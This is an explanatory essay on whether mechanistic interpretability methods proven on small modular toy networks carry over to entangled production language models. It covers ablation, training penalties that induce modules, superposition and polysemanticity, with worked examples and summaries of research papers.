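# Do interpretability methods proven on modular toy networks work on entangled production models?

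## What do "modular", "entangled" and "transfer" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network do what, and in what order, to turn its input into its output. The field exists because people specify how models learn, but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers often try out a new method on a small network whose workings they can check. Success there does not show that the method will also work on the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

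### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. It is made of units, or *neurons*, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one neuron influences another. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple rule (a common one replaces negative totals with zero) and passes on the result, called its *activation*, which changes with the network's input. The simplest arrangement is the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a stack of layers in which each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

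Language models use a more elaborate design, the *transformer*. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this shared stream, computes something and adds the result back. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLPs transform the information at a single position. Because each component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the original input plus the outputs of all earlier components. This lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from separate components.

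In *ablation*, researchers switch off a part to find out what it does. They set its activations to zero, to an average value, or to values taken from a different input. If a behaviour collapses, the part was necessary for it. To test whether the part is sufficient, they leave it running and overwrite everything else.

### One function, two networks

A composite function, y = g(f(x)), feeds the output of one function into another. Let f(x) be |x|, the size of x without its sign, and let g subtract 1 and replace any negative result with 0. An input of −3 then gives f = 3 and y = 2.

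A modular MLP for this task has two layers. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which add up to |x|. One neuron in the second layer takes that sum, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. So f is in the first layer and g is in the second. An engineer can make g subtract 2 instead by changing one number, without changing f.

A different MLP produces the same output for every x with a single layer, so no experiment on inputs and outputs alone can distinguish it from the modular one. One neuron computes max(x − 1, 0), the other computes max(−x − 1, 0), and the network adds the two. It never computes |x|. Each neuron computes part of f, because it handles one sign of x, and part of g, because it subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. To subtract 2 instead of 1, the engineer must now change both neurons. Ablating either neuron ruins the whole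 task for half of the inputs and leaves neither f nor g intact. This network is *entangled*, meaning that its neurons and weights each take part in several computations.

Training can produce modular networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty that favours modular wiring. They learned four independent functions of one variable each, and their modules computed the right functions up to a scaling factor. How often modules arise without such a penalty is a separate question.

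Many toy experiments use *modular addition*, which is clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). "Modular" here describes the arithmetic, not the network, which may solve the task in a modular or an entangled way.

### Wiring and function

Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish two meanings of "modular" in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. *Structural modularity* means that neurons form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. *Functional modularity* means that different groups do different work. One criterion for functional modularity is separate modifiability, meaning that damage to one module leaves the others working.

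Béna and Goodman tested whether the first property leads to the second. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons each and showed each module its own image of a handwritten digit. The right answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even, so in principle each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. They then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network could use. For this network, a standard wiring score is Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which runs from 0 when the modules are fully connected to 0.5 when they are completely separate.

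Even above Q = 0.4, where at most about one in nine of the possible cross-connections remains, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply as Q neared its maximum. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons, and two of its three measures began to climb only when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections were left. These results show that two clear clumps in a wiring diagram may each be doing both jobs, but the networks are tiny and the task is artificial, so we cannot infer how often this happens.

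The opposite mistake is also possible, and describing it requires four more terms. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network uses and represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. A *basis* is a set of directions chosen to describe the activations, and the individual neurons are only the most obvious choice. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated features. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

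A researcher who examines a network one neuron at a time may wrongly conclude that it has no modules, because modules can lie along other directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such cases using double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. They trained small recurrent networks (which process input over several time steps) on eleven cognitive tasks and picked two with no shared requirements. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli.

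In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. When Saha and colleagues rotated the basis and ablated directions instead of neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of basis raised it to 0.47. The tanh networks were therefore fairly modular in function, even though they were entangled at the level of neurons. Networks that used softplus instead of tanh scored 0.59 when neurons were ablated, without any change of basis.

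Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and in Pythia, a family of open research models all trained on the same data. These models have between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and none is a production model. The evidence is also weaker than for the recurrent networks, because Saha and colleagues only checked whether one set of directions retrieved sentences with matching grammar and another retrieved sentences with matching meaning. They did not ablate either set to see what the model could no longer do.

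None of this requires superposition. A rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron even when there are dimensions to spare.

### Why researchers start small

Anyone can read the correct explanation off the weights in the |x| example, but a language model has no known correct explanation to check against, so a wrong one can go unnoticed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to create networks whose correct explanation is known. Researchers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train an ordinary network under an extra constraint that forces it to compute in a chosen way. They can then score an interpretability method by whether it recovers the explanation they put in.

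*Pando* (2026) brings part of this into language models. It finetunes a model to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields. The model is trained to follow a random decision tree that uses between one and four of those fields, and an interpretability method must then identify which fields drive the decisions. The ground truth is less complete than in a compiled network. It establishes which inputs matter, but *Pando* does not claim that the model stores its policy as a tree.

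The networks whose mechanisms are most fully known are also the least like a production model. A method that assumes separable parts may do well on them because their builders gave them such parts.

### Four tests of transfer

People who say that a method "works" on a larger model may mean any of four things, which run roughly from weak to strong.

The weakest form of transfer is that the method runs, meaning the computation is feasible and the procedure returns a result. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, reached this point for models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues. This was real engineering progress, but it doesn't show whether the directions mean anything.

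Readable output is output that a person can understand. Researchers often show that their explanations make sense to people but give less attention to whether the explanations match the model, a problem Barez and colleagues call the faithfulness–understandability gap. For instance, some tools translate activations into English sentences, but they may simply reconstruct the original prompt and produce a plausible explanation from it. That explanation would be as readable as an accurate one.

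A faithful explanation describes the computation that the network performs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match as well. The explanation "take the absolute value, subtract 1, cut off at zero" is behaviourally faithful to both of the small networks above, but explanatorily faithful only to the modular one.

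Checking the steps requires intervening on the model, with a test that can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a check that the explaining system could never have adapted to during training, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. In practice, researchers get partial faithfulness. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, the subset of parts said to carry out a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

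The most demanding test is whether someone can use the explanation to predict what the model will do on new inputs, or to make a precise edit that changes one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring prediction by how often people forecast the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The subtraction matters because people can guess a good deal about a language model's behaviour from its prompt alone.

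The order is not strict. Adding a well-chosen direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even when nobody can explain the mechanism, so an edit may succeed where faithfulness is unknown. A correct account of a mechanism may also give little control, because other parts of the network can compensate when the mechanism is edited. An edit is better evidence of understanding when the explanation predicted its effects, including side effects, before anyone tried it.

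### Does a finding carry over as well?

These tests concern methods. A finding, such as "this head in this layer does this job", may also transfer from one model to another in some respects but not others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, names five such respects. Components in two models may have the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same place in the network, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

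Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on a very simple component, the *1-back attention head*, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott used 36 Pythia models, nine at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Models of the same size differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Trott ran ten English stories through each model at 16 points in its training and measured the share of attention each head gave to the preceding token.

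Strong 1-back attention emerged at about the same point in small and large models, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens of text. One curve based only on training step, fitted to the strongest head in every network, accounted for 95% of the variance. In larger models, 1-back attention started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

The heads' position was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, and different model sizes agreed little, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. A researcher who finds a 1-back head in one network therefore can't count on finding one in the same place in a copy trained from another seed. The measurement still works on every copy, so here the method transfers better than the finding about where the heads are.

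Trott classified heads by where they direct attention and did not test what they contribute to predictions, which leaves the functional respect open. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran a causal test on a harder task, looking for heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning ("marinated" or "friendly"). Ablating the candidate heads made Pythia models worse at telling the meanings apart, particularly the 14-million-parameter model. The heads in that model were fragile when the experimenters moved the clue or changed its part of speech, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were robust to these changes. Studying only the small model would therefore have identified heads that do the right job but given too narrow an idea of how such heads can work.

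Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for the field as a whole. There is better evidence that different models arrive at similar algorithms than that they arrive at the same internal representations.

All of Trott's networks share one design and one set of training data, and the largest is still a small research model. Trott presents the case as a lower bound, because if findings did not generalise between networks this similar, there would be little hope of them generalising elsewhere. Trott concedes that testing larger models is hard because most models come without alternative seeds or saved training stages, which leaves outside researchers with only one finished copy to study.

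## When does a network divide a composite task into modules on its own?

An engineer can build the modular network for |x| by hand, but training starts from random weights and corrects only output errors, so it could just as easily arrive at the entangled version. In experiments on small networks, ordinary training often produces some division of labour. However, the clean modules that make toy networks easy to interpret have mostly come from training with an added penalty or added noise.

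### Searching for modules in trained networks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for modules by learning a mask over the weights of a normally trained network. They froze the weights, gave each one an on/off switch, and trained only the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork that can do the subtask. The switches are only on or off because rescaling the weights might create a function that the network had never learned.

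They asked whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it uses the same weights when it performs the same function twice. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped in the input and output layers but less in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. An MLP reduced to its addition weights tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers when reduced in the same way, which suggests that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM.

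For the second question, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They learned two adders, though one would be enough if they could send both pairs through it. With only the weights for a + b left on, the MLP scored 100% on the first sum and 1% on the second, which is no better than guessing. With those weights removed and all the others kept, it scored 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. A researcher who located "the adder" in this network would have found only one of two copies.

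Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network must bring it numbers from different places and send the results to different places. In a standard network, the same weights move and transform information, and training rarely finds weights that only move it.

Csordás and colleagues found a related problem in SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then learned masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. Accuracy fell sharply on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for that word. They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than a general rule for "twice". The test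 may be somewhat harsh, because the penalty favours any shortcut that handles the subset with fewer weights, even if the network also contains the general rule.

Unlike these experiments, *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looked for the intermediate steps of a single composite task. In one task, a network sees four images and must pick the odd one out. Three show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth does not. The network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn a single template for the combination. Lepori and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on such tasks, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on similar tasks about grammatical agreement.

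Lepori and colleagues then learned a mask for each subroutine. If "inside" has its own module, that module should do better on images that break only the "inside" rule than on images that break only the "touching" rule, and removing it from the network should reverse the pattern. Most of the results fit this prediction, but the size of the effect varied widely. In a ResNet50 trained on number and contact, contact had a small module, while the weights for number were more spread out. Because a search over masks can also find structure that training did not create, they repeated the search on networks with random weights. In three cases, the results from the trained networks were not significantly different from these controls.

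This is the best evidence here that modules can form spontaneously, because Lepori and colleagues trained the networks without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) or a penalty on the weights. But the subroutines were two detectors working in parallel rather than in sequence, and the researchers had to specify them before they could look for them. Starting from pretrained weights made the modules in BERT-Small more consistent but had no clear benefit in the image networks.

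### Networks trained under a penalty

Two penalties on weights are common in this research. An *L1 penalty* adds a term to the training loss that is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, which pushes many weights to zero. An *L2 penalty* uses the squared size, so it shrinks large weights but has little effect on those close to zero. *Weight decay*, a routine part of training, works like an L2 penalty.

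In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) compared networks with and without such penalties. Their MLP had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and received two seven-digit binary inputs, a and b. It had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) all at once, with a separate group of outputs for each rule. After training, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed.

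They summarised the results in a score, M. For each weight, let p_r be the share of its importance that belongs to rule r. With five rules, the weight scores

(Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5),

which is 0 if it matters equally to all five rules and 1 if it matters to only one. A weight that serves two rules equally scores 0.375. M is the average over the weights selected as important, with the more important ones counting for more.

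Without a penalty, the median values of M in the three blocks of hidden-layer weights were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 after training. These are roughly the values we would see if each important weight served two or three of the five rules. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, M in the deepest block rose to 0.883. The first block remained much less specialised, which makes sense because all five rules start from the same two inputs. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength gave lower M in the deeper blocks and produced larger, less accurate subnetworks.

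Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights important to one rule. Under the L1 penalty, these small subnetworks did nearly as well as the full network on their own rule, but worse on the others. The pattern also appeared with logical rules instead of arithmetic, with images of digits instead of binary inputs, and in a tiny transformer with two blocks, although the drop on other rules varied. They compared penalties only in the MLP, so the transformer result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

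In their final test, they rebuilt a(a + b) from parts. They ran the addition subnetwork on a and b, converted its output to binary digits, and fed these digits and a into the multiplication subnetwork. A second version computed a² and ab and then added them. At the two stronger penalties, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on this rule without retraining, so the subnetworks can be used as components. But they did the routing themselves, which Csordás and colleagues had identified as the difficult part, so the test does not show that the original network computes a(a + b) by reusing its own adder. Rebuilding also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger and more diffuse.

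An L1 penalty may concentrate each weight's importance on one rule without producing wiring that falls into visible groups. In a small regression task, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network that was not modular. They proposed *brain-inspired modular training*, which gives every neuron a position in space and adds the cost

λ Σ d|w|,

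where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Long connections therefore cost more than short ones. Every so often the procedure also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

One task was the composite function y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), where the natural first step is to compute the sum under the root. The trained network's third hidden layer had only one active neuron, and its activation closely tracked that sum. The network thus had an identifiable f (the sum) followed by an identifiable g (the square root). The error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but was still small. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

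Visible groups of neurons do not always have separate functions. A network that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 split into three groups of neurons, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The groups seemed to jointly determine a single answer, as in a vote, so the network's structure was modular, but it did not have three functions that could be disabled separately. Liu and colleagues tested only toy problems and left open whether the method would work on large language models.

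A constraint on the neurons can have a similar effect. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), recurrent networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units developed more modular and sparser wiring than the baselines.

Papers often call this kind of modularity "emergent", which is accurate in that nobody drew the boundaries between modules in advance. But in these experiments, the networks became modular because of a penalty that the researchers added.

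### Noise and the cost of mixing

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* states that standard training tends not to find modular solutions even when the task is modular. On its main task, learning four independent functions, a network can keep the four channels separate or mix them in early layers and unmix them later, and there are far more ways to mix and unmix them than to keep them separate.

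The researchers added random noise to every neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. Networks trained with no noise, or with noise of constant size (α = 0), were mixed. Networks formed four separate channels when the noise grew with the activation's magnitude (α = 1 or 2).

The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer. Noise in that layer passes through the outgoing weights W, and on average it adds

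σ² Σ W² |h|^α

to the squared error, where σ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over all outgoing weights. If α = 0, the activations drop out and only the squared weights remain, which is an L2 penalty. The sum of squared weights stays the same when one rotates the basis of the hidden layer, so mixing the channels costs nothing extra. If α is greater than 0, the cost also depends on how active each neuron is, and mixing can become more expensive.

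Adding this penalty to the training objective, without any noise, also produced modules. Dropout with a 5% chance of switching off each neuron did too, because the disturbance it causes also grows with the activation. Modularity also depended on the nonlinearity. Linear networks stayed mixed on the main task, and networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, became less modular than networks with ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero.

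The same penalty could also separate the steps of a composite task. In one version, the target function first blended two of the inputs and then applied the four separate functions. The trained network blended those two inputs in its first layer and kept four channels after that. The network also did the blending last when the target function did.

Forming these modules took a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs nearby examples that differ in that input, and the same is true for every input. By the paper's estimate, the number of examples needed grows as D × m^D, where D is the number of separate variables and m is the number of examples needed for one. With m = 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four variables and 800 million for eight, up to a constant factor.

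In separate experiments on function composition, researchers divided the networks' first layers into modules before training. The target function had the form χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)), where each Greek letter is a function of one variable. The divided networks learned the right component functions and predicted well on combinations of inputs outside the training range, while fully connected networks did much worse. These experiments show that built-in modules can help a network generalize, but they don't show that training will create modules.

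### When is a mixed representation better?

The inputs so far have varied independently, which favours modularity. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) identifies exactly which data lead to modules in a simple model. A layer of neurons must encode several variables so that a linear readout can recover them perfectly. Each activation is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, and it can't be negative. The best code is the one that meets these requirements with the lowest total of squared activations and squared weights. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

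For two variables with mean zero, the best code is modular if, for all nonzero w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)².

Here "min" is the lowest value in the data and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average of the product. The formula assumes that each variable extends at least as far above zero as below it, which can always be arranged by flipping the variable's sign. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, the best code contains mixed neurons.

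Suppose first that s₁ and s₂ are each either −1 or 1 and that all four combinations are equally common. A modular code uses the neurons s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the added 1 keeps them from going negative. Each has an average squared activation of 2, for a total of 4. A mixed code can use (s₁ + s₂ + 2)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂ + 2)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the overall size of the weights the same. The added constant must now be 2 because s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ can each be as low as −2. The total is 6, so the modular code needs less squared activation. The condition gives the same result, since for w₁ = w₂ = 1 the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

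Now suppose the only combinations are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), again equally common. The variables are still uncorrelated and still run from −1 to 1, but they never reach their extremes together. The mixed neurons now need a constant of only 1, so mixing is better, with a total cost of 2 compared with 3 for the modular code. The left side of the condition falls to 1 while the right side stays at 2.

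Whether a network forms modules depends mainly on whether the data include the corners, where both variables are extreme. Modules can form even when the variables are strongly correlated. If s₁ and s₂ are each either −1 or 1 and agree 80% of the time, all four corners still occur and the modular code remains the best.

Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. These two variables were independent, but the hidden layer separated them only when training penalized activity and weights. Removing the corner combinations of the two variables from the data made individual neurons increasingly respond to both, whereas removing the combinations on the diagonal did not.

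The exact theorem covers only a linear code with perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations did not affect the best code, so a corner that almost never occurs may not matter. In their analysis of this model, as in the noise experiments, the penalty on activity drives modularity and the L2 penalty on the weights does not.

### Specialisation without a penalty

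Individual neurons can specialise under weaker conditions. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data in 25 clusters. The correct output depended on a different input direction in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels and had no component for sorting inputs.

A neuron counted as specialised if its weights lay almost entirely in the plane defined by one cluster's centre and that cluster's predictive direction. With ReLU, about 16% of the neurons that mattered to the output were specialised, compared with none in a random baseline. Of these specialised neurons, 66% got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster, with all clusters weighted equally. With SwiGLU, an activation common in current language models, 58% of the neurons that mattered were specialised,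 and 72% of those got more than half from their own cluster. In a second data set with 50 clusters, nearly all the specialised ReLU neurons responded mainly to their own cluster.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialisation can arise without any penalty. In an idealised version of training that minimises only the squared error, each neuron that starts with very small random weights almost surely aligns with a single cluster early on. The proof covers only one symmetrical kind of data and does not show that the neurons respond only to their own cluster.

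Here the network divides the task by case rather than by step. The task has two natural steps, identifying the cluster and then applying its rule, but a specialised neuron takes part in both because its weights combine the cluster's centre with its predictive direction. Ablating the right neurons could remove the network's ability to handle cluster 7, but it could not separate identifying the cluster from applying its rule.

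### What language-model training has in common with these experiments

Ordinary language-model training includes few of the conditions that produced clean modules. It normally uses weight decay, the type of penalty that did little or nothing to increase modularity in the experiments above. It does not normally include an L1 penalty or a penalty on long connections or activity. Dropout was common in earlier models such as GPT-2, but developers of many later large models left it out.

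The activation functions are a closer match. Like ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU do not level off for large positive inputs, and Abedsoltan and colleagues found specialised neurons with both. But the values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, so Dorrell and colleagues' argument about the penalty for keeping activations above zero does not apply to the stream directly. It is also unclear whether the features of text meet the condition that their argument places on the data.

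Some large language models are built with separate blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This makes their wiring more modular, but each expert may not have a distinct job. In Béna and Goodman's networks, modules specialised only weakly until they were almost disconnected from one another.

Language models may still have modules. BERT-Small developed some without a penalty, and a much larger model trained on far more varied data may behave differently from any of these networks. But these results do mean that a method's success on a network trained to be modular is weak evidence about a model trained in the ordinary way. Dorrell and colleagues' theory also assumes that there are more neurons than variables to encode, so each variable can have its own neuron. A language model that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot give each feature its own neuron.

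## What do superposition and polysemanticity do to a network's parts?

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so reading, ablating or editing one feature affects others. The clearest account of why training produces these overlaps comes from a model small enough that its simplest case can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

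### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to pass a list of features through a layer with too few dimensions and then restore the list. The network's output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x lists the values of n features, and the matrix W turns them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Its transpose, Wᵀ, turns those m numbers back into n. The list b contains adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the output and x, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

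Without the ReLU, the best network gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. A network with the ReLU does the same when most features are active at once. As features become rarer, it starts to represent extra features in shared dimensions, beginning with the less important ones. At first these form antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions. When features are rarer still, other arrangements appear, such as five features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions.

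The ReLU lets features share dimensions with little error. When one feature is active, features that point away from it receive a negative signal, which the ReLU removes. Features that point slightly towards it receive a small positive signal. A negative bias can cancel that too, although the bias also shrinks genuine signals. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare.

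### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both must pass through a single dimension. The network can share the dimension by using W = (1, −1) and zero biases. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the hidden value is 0, so both outputs are 0 instead of 1, and the total squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

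Alternatively, the network can store the first feature perfectly and always guess the mean, p, for the second. The expected error is then the variance of the second feature, p(1 − p). Sharing is better when 2p² < p(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 1/3. At p = 0.5, the expected error is 0.5 with sharing and 0.25 with the second feature dropped. At p = 0.01, it is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 with the second feature dropped, about fifty times as much.

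The threshold depends on the details of the comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the same example but uses 0 as the guess for the dropped feature. This raises the error for that feature from p(1 − p) to p, so sharing is better up to p = 1/2. Adjusting the biases in the shared version would also lower its error slightly.

The example also shows how a linear probe, a standard interpretability tool that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of activations, can mislead. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe here explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU recovers rare features almost perfectly. A researcher could therefore get a mediocre probe score for a feature that the network can recover well. Both features also depend on the one hidden number, so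 setting it to zero removes both.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks also switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, representing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. With many features, the overall change can be smoother. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and almost entirely ignored others, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the width grew, the share of features represented rose continuously to 100%.

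Their theory predicts that the width needed to represent all n features grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. In their setting, this is about 265 times a constant of order one. Even below that width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. A wider network thus uses much of its extra room to represent features that a narrower one drops, and its features can still overlap.

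### Why a neuron may respond to several things

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. The other main explanation is that the network has no more features than dimensions, but the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons. Those directions can then be at right angles to each other even if every neuron responds to several features. The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues fit this second explanation.

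Chance can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training kept them there. Shi and colleagues, who review this work in a survey, report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained language model.

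The cause matters because a rotation can fix misalignment but not superposition. If the features are at right angles, a researcher who finds the right basis can ablate one and leave the others intact. No basis allows this for five features spaced evenly around a circle. Removing one feature's direction reduces the signal for two of the others to 90% of its original strength and for the other two to 35%. Functional modularity is then a matter of degree, because disabling one feature in superposition always weakens others.

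Overlaps are usually much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they add up. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1 from the feature itself. Ablating one direction may therefore do little harm to other features, while ablating a large group could do much more.

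Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features, where features in the same set tended to be active together. The network placed features from the same set nearly at right angles, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. If language models do this too, researchers who test a method on one narrow kind of text might find cleanly separated parts and miss their overlap with features that occur in other text.

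### Computing with shared neurons

Besides training networks to store and recover features, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. Without sharing neurons, each input needs two, as in the earlier |x| example, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were rare enough, the networks shared neurons and handled more features than they had neurons. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons served a single feature while others in the same network served several.

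One example shows why the parts of such a network are hard to interpret separately. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(2a − b/2), and the network adds h/2 to its output for |a| and 2h to its output for |b|. If a = 0 and b = −1, then h = 1/2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the output for |b| and adds an error of only 1/4 to the output for |a|. If a = 1 and b = 0, then h = 2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to the output for |a| but adds an error of 4 to the output for |b|.

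In the network that Elhage and colleagues inspected, a second neuron corrected this kind of error. Whenever the error would have occurred, it pushed the affected output far below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero. Ablating the second neuron in the example would make the network output 4 for |b| whenever a = 1. A researcher might conclude that this neuron computes something about b, when it only cancels a side effect of the first neuron.

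Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, which need to represent many rare features, such as people whose names seldom appear in text. They thought superposition itself would probably carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the neat geometric arrangements.

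### How much superposition do language models have?

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looked for superposition in language models and proposed that it helps explain why larger models predict text better. The paper distinguishes two regimes. In weak superposition, a network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest, so its loss comes from the ignored features. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all features, and its loss comes from the overlaps between them.

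In the second regime, doubling the width should halve the loss from interference. This loss depends on the squared overlaps between feature directions. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The prediction held in the toy models for many distributions of feature frequency, but not when a few features were much more common than the others.

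Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly released language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Most of these are research models or older releases, although the public has also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the token's row in the output matrix as that feature's direction. The output matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

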